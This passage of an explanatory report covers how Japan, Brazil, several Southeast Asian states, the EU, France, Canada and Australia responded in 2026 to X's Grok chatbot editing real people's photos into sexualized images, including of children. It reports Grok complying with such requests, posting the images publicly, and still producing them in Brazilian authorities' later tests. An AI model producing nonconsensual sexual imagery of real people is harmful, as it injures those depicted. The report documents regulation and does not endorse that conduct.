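It is unclear whether X gave the Cabinet Office the plan it had asked for, or whether the office later issued guidance under Article 16. In November a government working group on the AI law acknowledged that some companies had not cooperated with investigations under that article. 日本時事新聞 notes that the group did not identify the companies or investigations, so X may or may not have been among them.

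Police continued to pursue individual users. In August, officers in Tokyo arrested a 32-year-old company employee on suspicion of using generative AI to make and distribute obscene deepfakes of real women, according to The Tokyo Reporter's *Hyogo man accused of creating AI deepfake porn of woman* (2026). The bikini picture from Osaka would not count as obscene.

Japanese police received 79 reports or requests for help about sexual deepfakes of people under 18 from January to September 2025, according to Jiji Press's *Over Half of Deepfakes with Under-18 Victims Made by Classmates* (2025). More than half involved pupils at the victim's own school. The number of cases then more than doubled in the first half of 2026, Tuoi Tre News reported in *Child sexual deepfakes more than double in Japan in 1st half* (2026). These figures cover all AI tools, and the rise may partly reflect greater willingness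 to go to the police after months of news about Grok. Still, they suggest that changes at X alone would have left much of the problem in Japanese schools unsolved, since pupils could use the downloadable software that officials had found in 2025.

In July the Justice Ministry drafted a report on protecting people from generative AI, but it dealt with the portraits and voices of famous people, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to protect rights of voices over generative AI use* (2026). An actress whose likeness has commercial value stands to gain more from it than the woman in Osaka.

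The government's largest step was a plan to add penalties to the AI law. The working group first met on 28 October, and on 27 November the AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill, which ministers want to submit to parliament. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) attributes the change to the rise in cyberattacks that use AI. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies that disobey government orders could face fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), and individuals up to a year in prison.

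The working group wanted these penalties to apply only when a company refused to report to the government or follow its orders, not when it developed or ran a harmful AI system. They would also cover foreign companies with enough users in Japan. Both provisions of the bill would correct the weakness exposed in January, when X did not respond to Japan's request.

But the group limited the new duties to powerful AI systems that could cause serious disruption through cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, or unexpected behavior. It considered a general law on all AI risks inappropriate and left other harms, including sexualized images, to existing laws and guidelines. If the bill passes in this form and another chatbot edits photos of women to put them in bikinis, the Cabinet Office will probably have to send a request to the chatbot's maker, as it did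 with X.

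## Brazil: from a lawmaker's call for suspension to an order

Brazil's authorities, like Japan's, began with a document that was not legally binding on X. But the Brazilian bodies that signed it could fine X or take it to court, and three weeks later two of them ordered X to meet their main demand.

Brazil's response to Grok included a complaint by Erika Hilton in early January, a joint recommendation on 20 January and an order on 11 February. News reports often confuse these three kinds of act. Anyone can file a complaint asking an authority to act on a suspected violation, and the authority decides what to do with it. In Brazil, a recommendation is a written demand from public bodies. It is not binding, but ignoring it can lead to fines or a lawsuit. An order is binding, and a company can be punished simply for disobeying it.

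### Hilton's complaint

Hilton represents São Paulo in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Brazil's congress, for the left-wing party PSOL. She reported Grok to the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office (MPF) and to ANPD, the data protection agency, for violating people's rights over their images and personal information, according to Correio Braziliense (2026). On 5 January, Santiago (2026) reported in *X’s Grok should be banned in Brazil over explicit deepfakes, lawmaker says* that Hilton also wanted Grok suspended in Brazil.

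A technical note by ANPD (2026) summarizes Hilton's complaint. She argued that Grok let people edit photographs that others had posted, with no effective check on consent, age or purpose, and that X should have foreseen the result. She accused the company of making sexual images easy to produce and spread, building no effective safeguards, failing to ban users who had requested illegal images, and leaving abusive images in its AI training data. The authorities did not take up the accusation about training data in their recommendation, which concerned what Grok produced and what X did about it.

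"All of this is crime," Hilton wrote on social media. The authorities later called only part of the abuse criminal. For images of women, they cited Article 147-B of Brazil's Penal Code, on psychological violence, which covers humiliating a woman in a way that causes her emotional harm, including by using AI to alter her image. A prosecutor using that article would have to prove the harm, but would not have to prove that a bikini picture was obscene, as was difficult in India and Japan.

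Hilton, one of 513 deputies in the Chamber, could question ministers and file complaints, but she had no authority to suspend Grok. Only a court, or a regulator with that power under the law, can suspend a service. Alisson Possa, who teaches digital law at Ibmec Brasília, told Correio Braziliense that judges could impose heavy daily fines, block a company's revenue and, as a last resort, restrict the service. Brazil's Supreme Court had imposed such a restriction on X in 2024, in a different dispute.

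As a lawmaker, Hilton could help change the law, but no bill could pass quickly enough to stop Grok in January. The Senate had already passed a bill on AI, which was then before her chamber. The human rights ministry told Correio Braziliense that it was "deeply concerned" about the images and called the bill an essential step towards holding platforms responsible.

### The other complaints

On 12 January, the Institute for Consumer Defence (Idec), a Brazilian nonprofit, wrote to a government committee that protects children's rights online and includes the justice and human rights ministries. Idec treated Grok as a defective product under Brazil's consumer code, which requires a service to be as safe as people can legitimately expect and protects bystanders as well as customers. A woman whose photograph someone else gives to Grok counts as a bystander, even if she has never used X.

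Idec took its complaint to ANPD on 14 January. Correio Braziliense reported that Idec had asked for Grok's suspension, but Idec describes a narrower request. In its introduction to AI Forensics' *Grok sem limites*, the Portuguese translation of Bouchaud's report, Idec says it asked for the immediate suspension of the functions that use real people's data. Grok could still have answered questions and drawn imaginary scenes.

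The Alana Institute, which campaigns for children's rights, complained to ANPD two days later. By then, some lawmakers from the governing Workers' Party had also asked federal prosecutors in the capital to investigate Grok, and 36 of the party's deputies had called for a temporary suspension and the immediate removal of the images, according to MLex's *Brazil probe of X's Grok over deepfakes sought by Lula's party* (2026). The deputies had no power to suspend the service themselves.

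Some of the pressure came from inside the government. The digital policy office in the presidency's communications secretariat filed its own complaint with ANPD. The justice ministry's digital rights secretariat was unimpressed by a letter it had received from X. *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026) reports that the secretariat treated X's admission that its policies had failed as evidence of a design defect, and recommended that several agencies act together.

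It is hard to say how much Hilton's complaint contributed to what followed. ANPD's inspectors would probably have opened a case without it, since they began testing Grok on 9 January, after the first press reports, and recorded receiving her complaint on the 14th. But the joint recommendation repeats, almost word for word, her description of the problem as automated editing of other people's images without effective checks.

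### Why ANPD chose a recommendation

In the technical note, signed on 20 January, ANPD's inspectors proposed opening an inspection case on Grok's sexualized images, separate from the agency's 2024 case on X's use of personal data to train the chatbot. They also proposed issuing recommendations jointly with other public bodies. If that proved impossible, ANPD alone would order X to immediately stop Grok from making the images.

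That fallback order has almost the same wording as the first point of the recommendation the authorities issued the same day. ANPD's inspectors had therefore already considered a binding order with the same content, but preferred joint action.

They did not propose a suspension, although their note describes the limits that Malaysia and Indonesia had placed on Grok as "more rigorous" measures. IAPP's *The Grok case in Brazil*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, confirms that ANPD opened an administrative proceeding alongside the recommendation.

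ANPD enforces data protection law, the justice ministry's National Consumer Secretariat (Senacon) enforces the consumer code, and MPF can bring lawsuits on behalf of the public. Because the three acted jointly, X would find it harder to answer them by disputing whether one law applied to Grok.

### The recommendation of 20 January

MPF, Senacon and ANPD addressed their recommendation to X Brasil, the company's Brazilian subsidiary. It has five points:

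1. X should immediately take measures to stop Grok from using real photographs, videos or voice recordings to make sexualized or eroticized content of children, or of identifiable adults who have not authorized it. The measures should apply to every plan and version of Grok.
2. Within 30 days at most, X should set up clear procedures to find, review and delete such content already on the platform.
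3. X should urgently enforce its own policies on nonconsensual nudity and child sexual exploitation, and prove this in monthly reports from the end of February. The reports should show that it was permanently suspending the accounts responsible and preventing their owners from opening new ones.
4. X should give people an accessible and effective way to report the misuse of their personal data, especially in fake sexual images, and should answer them in reasonable time.
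5. X should write a data protection impact assessment of Grok's image editing.

The authorities' phrase "sexualized or eroticized" is broad enough to cover many bikini pictures, which X's own ban on "explicit" images may not cover. For adults, though, they limited their demand to identifiable people, whereas India's ministry had demanded that Grok generate no nudity at all. X had recently restricted image requests to @Grok to paying subscribers, but the authorities' first point applied to every plan, so paying 28 reais a month should not have let anyone use Grok to undress a stranger.

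Some press reports wrongly said that Brazil had given xAI 30 days to stop Grok from circulating fake sexual images. The recommendation went to X Brasil, and the authorities wanted Grok to stop making the images immediately. The 30 days were for the procedures in the second point. *Brazil recommends X block sexualized content using Grok* (Nascimento, 2026), an article for Brazil's state news agency, distinguished the immediate demand from the 30-day deadline.

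Suppose a man used Grok to undress a woman in Recife on 3 January, then tried again with another photograph of her on 21 January. Under the recommendation, Grok should have refused the second request. The first picture might still have been on X, and the company had until 19 February to set up a system for finding and deleting such images. The authorities set no date by which every picture had to be removed.

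They gave X until 27 January to confirm that it had carried out the first point, say whether it accepted the others, and supply a timetable for them. They set no separate deadline for the fourth and fifth points. X had one week to reply, compared with the 72 hours that India first allowed.

The third point was based on a 2025 Supreme Court judgment that gives platforms a duty of care, meaning they must prevent foreseeable serious harm as well as remove individual posts on demand. The authorities wanted X to show that it was meeting this duty and that the spread of the images was not a "systemic failure". X had already promised its users most of this. Its published policies said it would immediately and permanently suspend accounts that originally posted nonconsensual intimate images.

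In an impact assessment, a company explains what personal data it uses, why, on what legal basis and with what risks. ANPD wanted X to estimate the risk to people in the photographs with and without safeguards, and to state what level of risk it considered acceptable. Such assessments are meant to find problems before they hurt anyone. Grok had been editing photographs on X for about nine months by then, so X would have been writing it after much of the damage was done, though the assessment could still have shown which safeguards were missing.

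### What X risked by ignoring it

Prosecutors in Brazil regularly issue recommendations. In a document from another case, MPF cites its legal power to recommend improvements to services of public relevance and to set a reasonable deadline. The recipient may refuse, but prosecutors can then go to court, where the recipient would struggle to claim it didn't know about the problem, as with India's notice. The São Paulo branch of MPF had already opened a preliminary case on Grok.

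Barbosa and Romani (2026), in *Brazil issues recommendation for X to tackle fake sexualized content through Grok*, used the right term for the document and reported that the authorities could take further measures if X did not accept it. Several laws that the authorities cited show what those measures might be:

- Article 52 of the data protection law allows fines of up to 2 percent of a company's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per violation, as well as daily fines. It also permits ANPD to suspend a company's processing of personal data, but only after it has imposed a lesser penalty, such as a fine, in the same case.
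- Article 12 of the Marco Civil, Brazil's main internet law, allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's revenue in the country and the suspension of activities that involve personal data.
- Article 35 of the consumer code allows customers to insist that a company deliver what it advertised. The authorities argued that X might be misleading its users by publishing rules against these images while tolerating them.

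So the suspension that Hilton had requested remained legally possible, but as a later step.

### Idec's objection

Idec thought the recommendation was far too weak and compared it to "sending a polite letter to a forest fire". It said that without a precautionary measure or a suspension, the violations would continue during the bureaucratic process.

The criticism was partly fair, because ANPD already had evidence and could act without completing a full sanctions case. Its own tests had just shown that Grok would still put a real person into a sexualized picture. In July 2024, it had used a preventive measure to stop Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts, with a daily fine of 50,000 reais if Meta disobeyed. It could have tried to stop Grok's image editing the same way. That would have come close to what Idec wanted and left the rest of the chatbot available.

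The recommendation served as a warning within a week, because X had to reply by 27 January. X might have challenged an immediate order in court just as quickly, arguing that it had no chance to respond. Still, the authorities took 22 days to reach an order that ANPD's inspectors had already drafted in substance.

### The order of 11 February

X Brasil replied on 27 January. It reported various measures but, according to Dias, said it had no technical or legal means to intervene in how the platform worked and that xAI ran the @Grok account. The authorities found the reply inadequate. MPF complained that the information X supplied was either generic or not specifically about the Grok incident, and the authorities' preliminary tests still produced the images.

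On 11 February the three bodies announced their requirements for X. Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, describes each body's demands. ANPD and Senacon ordered X to prevent Grok, in all its versions, from making sexualized content of children or of identifiable adults without consent. They gave X five business days to submit detailed documents proving that its corrections worked. MPF required monthly reports on X's actions against nonconsensual deepfakes, including the number of posts removed and accounts suspended.

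The order to stop the images applied immediately, as the recommendation's first point had, and X had five business days to prove that it had obeyed. Some coverage again did not separate these two deadlines. Citizen Digital's *Brazil orders X to 'immediately' block Grok sexualized deepfakes* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, said that X had five days to comply.

The authorities were asking the same things of Grok as before, but they had changed the legal force of the demand and the evidence they would accept. In January X could reply with a statement and a timetable. Now it had to list the measures it had already adopted and provide figures and other details that the authorities could check, including its average response time and the criteria it used to identify images. India's ministry had sent a second letter after receiving a similarly vague reply.

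If X disobeyed, it faced daily fines, a formal sanctions case or a lawsuit, possibly for damages. MPF cannot fine a company itself, so it would have had to ask a court to do so. All three bodies continued their own investigations. Luã Cruz, who coordinates Idec's work on digital rights, told Dias that strict measures had become "the most viable path" after X's repeated failures.

### What happened to X and Grok

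As of early December 2026, there were no reports that Brazil had fined X over Grok's images or suspended the chatbot. In June, Digital Policy Alert's timeline listed no step after the February order.

Grok was evidently still available in Brazil in August. Before the October elections, the country's electoral court required platforms to explain how they would protect the vote. X Brasil (2026) submitted a compliance plan that covers both the social network and Grok.

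It is unclear whether X's documents and monthly reports satisfied the authorities. No fine is known, which may mean that they did, or that the investigations were slow, since a company can defend itself and appeal before it has to pay.

### The decrees of May 2026

On 20 May the government issued two decrees, which detail how existing law applies and do not need a vote in congress. Decree 12.976, on protecting women online, prohibits using AI, or any other technology that alters a victim's image or voice, to create or modify intimate content of another person. Before this explicit ban on such images, ANPD had to build its case against Grok from general principles of data protection.

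The ban may be narrower than the January recommendation in one respect. "Intimate content" plainly covers a fake nude, but X could argue that an image of a woman in a bikini is not intimate. The authorities avoided that argument in January by writing "sexualized or eroticized".

Decree 12.975, which amends a 2016 decree, covers the duties of online platforms more generally, including their duty of care and their handling of criminal content and advertising. ANPD (2026) set up a separate monitoring exercise to see how platforms were complying.

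ANPD's monitoring of AI-made intimate images began later than planned. Its board had scheduled the work for June and July, but the operational plan by ANPD (2026) was signed on 20 August, with the aim of finishing by November. The agency would first use information from Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, to identify apps that put women at risk and were still available in Brazil. It would then ask Google and Apple how often people in Brazil had downloaded the apps from their stores between April and July, and who ran the apps.

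ANPD would use those answers to choose enough apps to cover at least 95 percent of the downloads, then ask their operators what they did to prevent abuse. An operator could face a sanctions case if it ignored the questions or if its answers suggested that it was breaking the decree.

Counting downloads is a sensible way to find the most popular undressing apps, but it is less suited to what happened in January, when users reached Grok through a social network they already had on their phones. The app stores also have no figures for websites, which the justice ministry was tracking separately. In July, the ministry identified 32 sites that used AI to make fake nudes from photographs and sent the list to ANPD and the Federal Police, according to *Ministério identifica 32 sites de IA que alteram fotos para gerar nudez* (Lucca, 2026).

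In August the government went further and sought to have 80 undressing sites blocked, as Jornal de Brasília's *Ministério pede bloqueio de 80 sites que têm ferramentas de IA* (2026) reported. In January and February, the authorities had not demanded that Grok be blocked. Blocking Grok would also have affected people who used it for other things, whereas an undressing site may have no other purpose.

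By late November, ANPD, the justice ministry and the Federal Police were checking what AI platforms did to stop users from making images of child sexual abuse. Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026) linked the checks to a rise in reports of child sexual exploitation. The monitoring under the women's protection decree was due to end that month, and ANPD would then decide whether to refer any of the companies for sanctions.

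## Countries that blocked Grok and countries that investigated first

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok between 10 and 16 January, but Brazil never did. Governments usually block a service within their country by telling internet providers to stop connecting customers to it. The European Union, France, Canada and Australia left Grok available while they investigated.

The three governments that blocked Grok had also made some inquiries first. Indonesia's ministry began looking into Grok on 7 January, three days before its block, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026). Malaysia's regulator wrote to X twice and read two replies before its block. But these governments acted on preliminary evidence, and X then had to persuade them to lift the blocks.

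| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi) | Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) | Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), through the telecoms regulator |
| **Legal basis** | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Laws on child pornography and cybercrime |
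| **Blocked Grok** | 10 January | 11 January | 16 January |
| **Let it return** | 1 February, conditionally | 23 January | 21 January |

### Indonesia

Alexander Sabar, the Komdigi official who supervises online services, said that Grok had no effective safeguards to stop people from making and sharing pornography based on real photographs of Indonesians. He called this an initial finding, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026).

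The ministry relied on Article 9 of its 2020 regulation, which requires online services to ensure they do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited content. Legal Literacy's *Komdigi temporarily suspends access to Grok on X* explains that the minister can order a service to remove such content and, if it refuses, cut off access or tell internet providers to do so. It is unclear whether the ministry gave X a removal order before the block. The same regulation gives platforms conditional immunity for what users post, much as India's Section 79 does.

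Meutya Hafid, the minister, announced a block on "the Grok application" without explaining which services she meant or how long it would last. At 7 a.m. on Monday, two days later, the newspaper Kompas tried Grok on its website and on X, and it answered questions on both. Ashri (2026), in *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia*, reported that only the image tools were limited, to paying X subscribers. The company had set that limit itself. Some users complained that direct messages on X had stopped working after the announcement, though nobody established that the block was the cause.

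The ministry confirmed on 14 January that it had met representatives of X. *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Grok could return if X adjusted its content moderation and registered Grok as an electronic system provider. Registration does not itself prevent sexualized images, but it brings a foreign company under the ministry's supervision. Indonesia had used the same regulation in 2022 to block PayPal and the games store Steam for not registering.

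On 1 February the ministry said it was restoring access conditionally, after X Corp. submitted a written commitment to improve the service and prevent abuse. Sabar called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process" (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026).

### Malaysia

MCMC wrote to both X Corp. and xAI on 3 January and again on 8 January, whereas India had written only to X. MCMC demanded technical safeguards against content that might break Malaysian law, including Section 233 of the 1998 act, which prohibits sending obscene, indecent or grossly offensive material online. X replied on 7 and 9 January. SoyaCincau's *MCMC* (2026) reports that the replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images, and that MCMC thought this did not address the risks in how Grok was designed and run. Other people may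 also see a picture in a public thread before a woman can report it.

Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, called X's response pro forma and ordered the block. He said it applied to the Grok application, not all of X, and that its length depended on how far X complied with Malaysian law, according to TechNave's *MCMC could sue X soon*.

On 13 January MCMC announced that it would take X Corp. and xAI to court. The Star's *MCMC to sue X over Grok misuse* (2026) reported that MCMC had appointed solicitors and said proceedings would begin "shortly". Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission announced commencement of legal action* (2026) summarizes MCMC's intended argument that the companies could be liable even for images users had requested, because they controlled Grok's design and safeguards. MCMC also accused them of not enforcing their own policies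 or complying with its two notices.

X's representatives met the ministry and MCMC on 21 January and then submitted documents describing the company's changes. MCMC lifted the block two days later. According to The Star's *X has submitted proof of remedial action over Grok misuse, says Fahmi* (2026), Fahmi said the regulator had confirmed that several of the measures worked as intended and that the problems users had complained about no longer occurred. He praised X for attending meetings and showing commitment to Malaysian law.

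MCMC does not appear to have filed the lawsuit. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case ends with the lifting of the block, and there are no later reports of a filing, a settlement or a judgment. The most likely explanation is that MCMC lost interest once X cooperated, but the regulator has not said so publicly.

MCMC is willing to sue a large American company. In November 2026 it filed two lawsuits against Google over YouTube, seeking 600 million ringgit in total, according to Malaysiakini's *MCMC sues Google for RM600m over ‘systemic failure’ to curb harmful content* (2026). MCMC had sent YouTube 74,703 reports between 1 January and 8 October, nearly all about online gambling, and said that YouTube had not responded to 4,950 of the gambling reports.

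Malaysia's newer Online Safety Act would have allowed substantial penalties, but it applies only to platforms with more than eight million users in the country, and X has fewer. Fahmi said the government would review the threshold because harmful material can start on a smaller platform and spread to others.

### The Philippines

The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January, two days after xAI announced limits on editing real people into revealing clothing. DICT and the country's cybercrime coordinating centre, CICC, asked the telecoms regulator to act, and it did so within 24 hours, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). Internet providers had to cut off Grok nationwide. DICT cited laws against child pornography and cybercrime.

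The block lasted five days. CICC said Grok's representatives had told it that the platform "will no longer allow any content manipulation", a much broader promise than the limits xAI had announced publicly. DICT described narrower changes when it confirmed Grok's return on 23 January. Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in PHL after safety fixes* (2026) lists tighter limits on prompts about real individuals, stricter moderation and stronger enforcement of acceptable-use rules. CICC said it would continue to monitor Grok.

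### The European Union's case against X

On 5 January a spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive, said of the images, "This is not 'spicy'. This is illegal." ("Spicy" was the name of Grok's mode for sexual content.) Three days later the Commission took a much milder step, ordering X to keep its documents on Grok without requiring any change to Grok. Hendrix and Jahangir note that the order extended an existing one about X's algorithms and its handling of illegal content, and that the Commission denied it was opening a new investigation.

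The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation also covers whether X had sent the Commission a risk assessment before launching functions that would greatly change the platform's risks.

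The Commission therefore does not have to prove that any particular picture was illegal. X could be in breach if it never wrote the assessment, or if it wrote one and ignored it. The risks X had to consider include illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's mental well-being, so the DSA is better suited to bikini pictures than an obscenity law is.

An EU case can take years. The Commission opened an earlier investigation of X in December 2023 and took two years to issue its first fine, which was 120 million euros for matters unrelated to Grok. The DSA allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It also allows interim measures in urgent cases, so the Commission could in principle have ordered a temporary change to Grok while it investigated. It is not known to have done so, and no decision in the Grok case had been reported by early December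 2026.

Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises X under EU privacy law, opened a separate inquiry in February.

### The EU ban on "nudification" tools

The EU also amended its AI Act to ban AI tools for "nudification", or undressing people in pictures. The ban took effect in early December 2026. It covers systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that can produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards against it.

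The safeguards rule is the relevant one for Grok because xAI could plausibly argue that it did not build Grok, a general chatbot, to undress people, but would find it harder to argue that Grok's safeguards in early January were reasonable. The ban also applies to AI developers whether or not their systems are connected to a social network, which avoids the difficulty India had in regulating Grok through X.

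Bikini pictures may well fall outside the ban, because it targets images that show intimate body parts or sexual acts. The ban is also too new for anyone to know which safeguards regulators will accept as reasonable.

### France's criminal investigation

French ministers reported the images to prosecutors on 2 January, calling them "manifestly illegal". The Paris prosecutor's office was already investigating X over suspected algorithm manipulation and fraudulent data extraction. It widened that investigation to cover sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial.

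On 3 February the prosecutor's cybercrime team searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not attend. The prosecutor's office told the BBC that it could continue whether or not the people it had summoned attended.

French prosecutors are investigating whether X or the people who ran it committed crimes, such as complicity in spreading child sexual abuse material. This is harder to prove than a missing risk assessment because prosecutors have to connect a company or a manager to an offence. But they can seize documents and put individuals on trial, which the Commission cannot do under the DSA. No trial over Grok's images had been reported by early December.

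The search had several purposes, so it is weak evidence of how seriously France took the images in particular. The investigation of X began well before the Grok scandal and might have led to a search anyway.

### Canada and Australia

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was already investigating X. On 15 January he expanded that investigation and opened a related one into xAI, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X* (2026). He asked whether the companies had valid consent to collect, use and disclose people's personal information to make the images, a question that applies to bikini pictures as well as fake nudes.

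On 11 June, Dufresne published his finding that both companies had broken Canada's private-sector privacy law. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that he recommended they suspend the tool until they had put safeguards in place. After almost five months, Canada's regulator was asking for something close to what the Brazilian consumer group Idec had requested in January.

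Canadian law lets the privacy commissioner investigate and make recommendations, but he has to go to court for a binding order. In its news release on the findings, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called for the power to issue orders and financial penalties. By early December there was no report that a court had ordered X or xAI to do anything as a result of the findings.

In January, Canada's government ruled out banning X. It preferred Bill C-16, which would make it a crime to share a sexual deepfake without consent. In the spring, members of parliament amended the bill to include "nearly nude" images. They voted down a broader amendment that would have covered sexualized or humiliating images, such as the pictures Grok users had requested of women in transparent swimwear or covered in blood and bruises.

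Formally, Australia did the least. Its eSafety Commissioner asked X for more information about the safeguards against misuse of Grok but had opened no formal proceedings by 26 January. Jahangir notes that X already had to answer the regulator's transparency notices about child sexual exploitation and generative AI. The commissioner's office was still assessing complaints about images of adults. It is unclear how X answered, and no Australian penalty over Grok is known.

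### Harm while an inquiry runs

Henry Aguda, the Philippine secretary of information and communications technology, gave the main argument for blocking Grok: "We could not afford to delay any further". FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content* reports that he was referring to the use of Grok for child pornography. A regulator that takes five months to reach a finding may get the law right but act too late to help the people in the pictures.

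This argument is unusually strong because Grok produced images so quickly in January. Dufresne cited research showing that Grok at one point generated well over 6,000 sexualized images an hour. At that rate, a week's delay would mean about a million more images. Nobody can reliably recall images that others have saved, but people who lose access to Grok for a week can use another chatbot.

But Grok did not keep posting images at that rate, because X limited its image replies to paying subscribers on 9 January and announced further restrictions on the 14th. Indonesia's block began after the first of these changes and the Philippine block after both, so the blocks came too late to prevent most of what Grok posted during the surge. If speed was the reason to block Grok, the time for an emergency measure was the first days of January, when no government took one.

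Unlike a block, an investigation can also produce a reasoned finding that people can cite in later disputes. Canada's investigation found that the companies broke the law. Malaysia announced a lawsuit that might have tested whether X and xAI were liable for images that users requested, but without a filing, no court could decide this.

### The censorship objection

Musk described attempts to block Grok or X as censorship. On 10 January, after Britain's prime minister had said that all options, including a ban, were open, Musk wrote that the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, called for sanctions on Britain if it banned X. Both remarks were about Britain, where Ofcom opened an investigation but did not block anything. The censorship objection applies more directly to the countries that imposed blocks.

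The simplest objection to blocking the whole chatbot is that it also affects people who use Grok for lawful speech, such as a student asking about chemistry or a journalist translating a document. Malaysia's regulator, MCMC, replied that its restriction was "preventive and proportionate", would last only until X introduced effective safeguards, and left the company free to negotiate. X remained available in Malaysia, so users could still post their opinions there.

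That is a reasonable answer for a block of 12 days, but it does not fully address the objection that the block was disproportionate. Grok's image tools caused the problem, and restricting only those tools would have left the rest of Grok available. Internet providers cannot easily do this. They can block Grok's website, but the connection is encrypted, so they cannot see whether a customer is requesting an image or a text answer. Only xAI could disable image editing and leave the rest running. A government that wants the narrower measure has to order xAI to take it, as Brazil did in February, and then find a way to enforce the order.

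Musk also complained of unequal treatment, saying that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT could put someone in a bikini too. When Kompas tested this, Gemini made an edited picture, as Musk had said, but ChatGPT objected that the request involved sexual clothing and that the subject's age was uncertain. Gemini gave the picture to the person who had asked for it, whereas @Grok posted its pictures publicly.

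The more serious worry is that a regulator that can cut off a service quickly, without first going to court, could do so over political speech as well. Indonesia's regulation covers "prohibited" content in general, and Malaysia's Section 233 extends to anything "grossly offensive". MCMC's second lawsuit against Google concerns YouTube's failure to remove republished videos featuring a blogger known as Papagomo, and Malaysiakini reports that the regulator's complaints include statements against government leaders. Fake sexual pictures of private individuals are very different from criticism of a minister, and the Grok blocks do not look like a pretext for suppressing such criticism.

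### What a block achieves when the images can come from abroad

The Malaysian block worked through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a web address into the numerical address of a server. An internet provider can refuse to translate Grok's address for its customers. Customers can get around this by choosing a different DNS service or using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* notes that many VPNs are free or cheap.

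When a user asked on X whether Grok still worked, the @Grok account replied that it did and called Malaysia's block "pretty lightweight". A chatbot is an unreliable source on the state of its own service, and the reply doesn't show where the user was, but it does show that @Grok was still posting on X. Blocking Grok's separate website doesn't affect this account, and Fahmi had said that Malaysia was not restricting X, so users there could presumably still see the account's posts.

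Malaysia's block on Grok applied to users in Malaysia, so it didn't stop people abroad from making sexualized images of women there. Suppose a woman in Kuala Lumpur has posted a photograph of herself on X. During the block, a man in the same city who wants to undress her in the photograph needs a VPN to use Grok's website, but a man in Texas doesn't. If the man in Texas tags @Grok under her photograph and Grok complies, the picture appears in her thread. Her colleagues in Malaysia can see it because X is still open to them, and most of the harm comes from people who know her seeing it.

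A company's own geoblock, which limits a feature only for users in certain countries, has the same weakness. Some of xAI's January restrictions applied only where the images were illegal. If xAI checks the location of the person making the request, a woman in Kuala Lumpur is protected from a request made in Texas only if the images are illegal in Texas.

Blocking all of X would have better protected the reputation within Malaysia of a woman targeted with a sexualized picture, but people elsewhere would still have seen the picture, and she would have lost access to her X account. Blocking only Grok was a compromise that probably stopped some casual use, since most people do not install a VPN to make one cruel joke. Nobody appears to have measured how many fewer images of Malaysians or Indonesians Grok made during the blocks.

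The blocks may have achieved more as pressure on the company. Before Malaysia blocked Grok, X had answered two notices from MCMC with replies that Fahmi considered a formality. Ten days after the block, X's representatives met with the ministry, and they later provided documents. In the Philippines, Grok's representatives approached the authorities. Japan, which only made a request, had received no response after a week.

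The timing makes it hard to tell whether the blocks won concessions from X. In the same two weeks, X faced investigations in Britain and California and the threat of more elsewhere, and on 14 January it announced its main restrictions for users worldwide. It may have offered Malaysia and Indonesia little beyond what it had already decided to do. Its assurances also did not guarantee that the problem was fixed. On 11 February, after all three countries that blocked Grok had restored access, Brazilian authorities said their own tests had still produced sexualized images.

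Adila Alfa Krisnadhi, who heads the undergraduate AI programme at the University of Indonesia, supported his government's block but told Kompas it was not enough, because only technical changes to Grok could prevent the images. Septiaji Eko Nugroho of Mafindo, an Indonesian group that fights misinformation, also supported the block and wanted the government to block 19 other AI undressing apps. This would stop more casual use, though the government would have to block each new app separately.

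Regulators could in theory overcome the problem of borders by acting together. Several regulators dealing with Grok, including Ofcom and Australia's eSafety Commissioner, belong to the Global Online Safety Regulators Network. Jahangir found that the network had no enforcement powers of its own and that its members would not disclose how closely they were cooperating over Grok. South Korea's regulator had earlier suggested that the network might one day run joint investigations if its members had the legal authority and wanted to.

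## The Princess of Wales and Britain's response

In or shortly before the first week of January 2026, X users had Grok make images of Catherine, Princess of Wales, in a bikini or undressed. Kensington Palace, her office, declined to comment, according to Geo News' *Kensington Palace declines to comment as Princess Kate caught in AI scandal*, which cites the Express.

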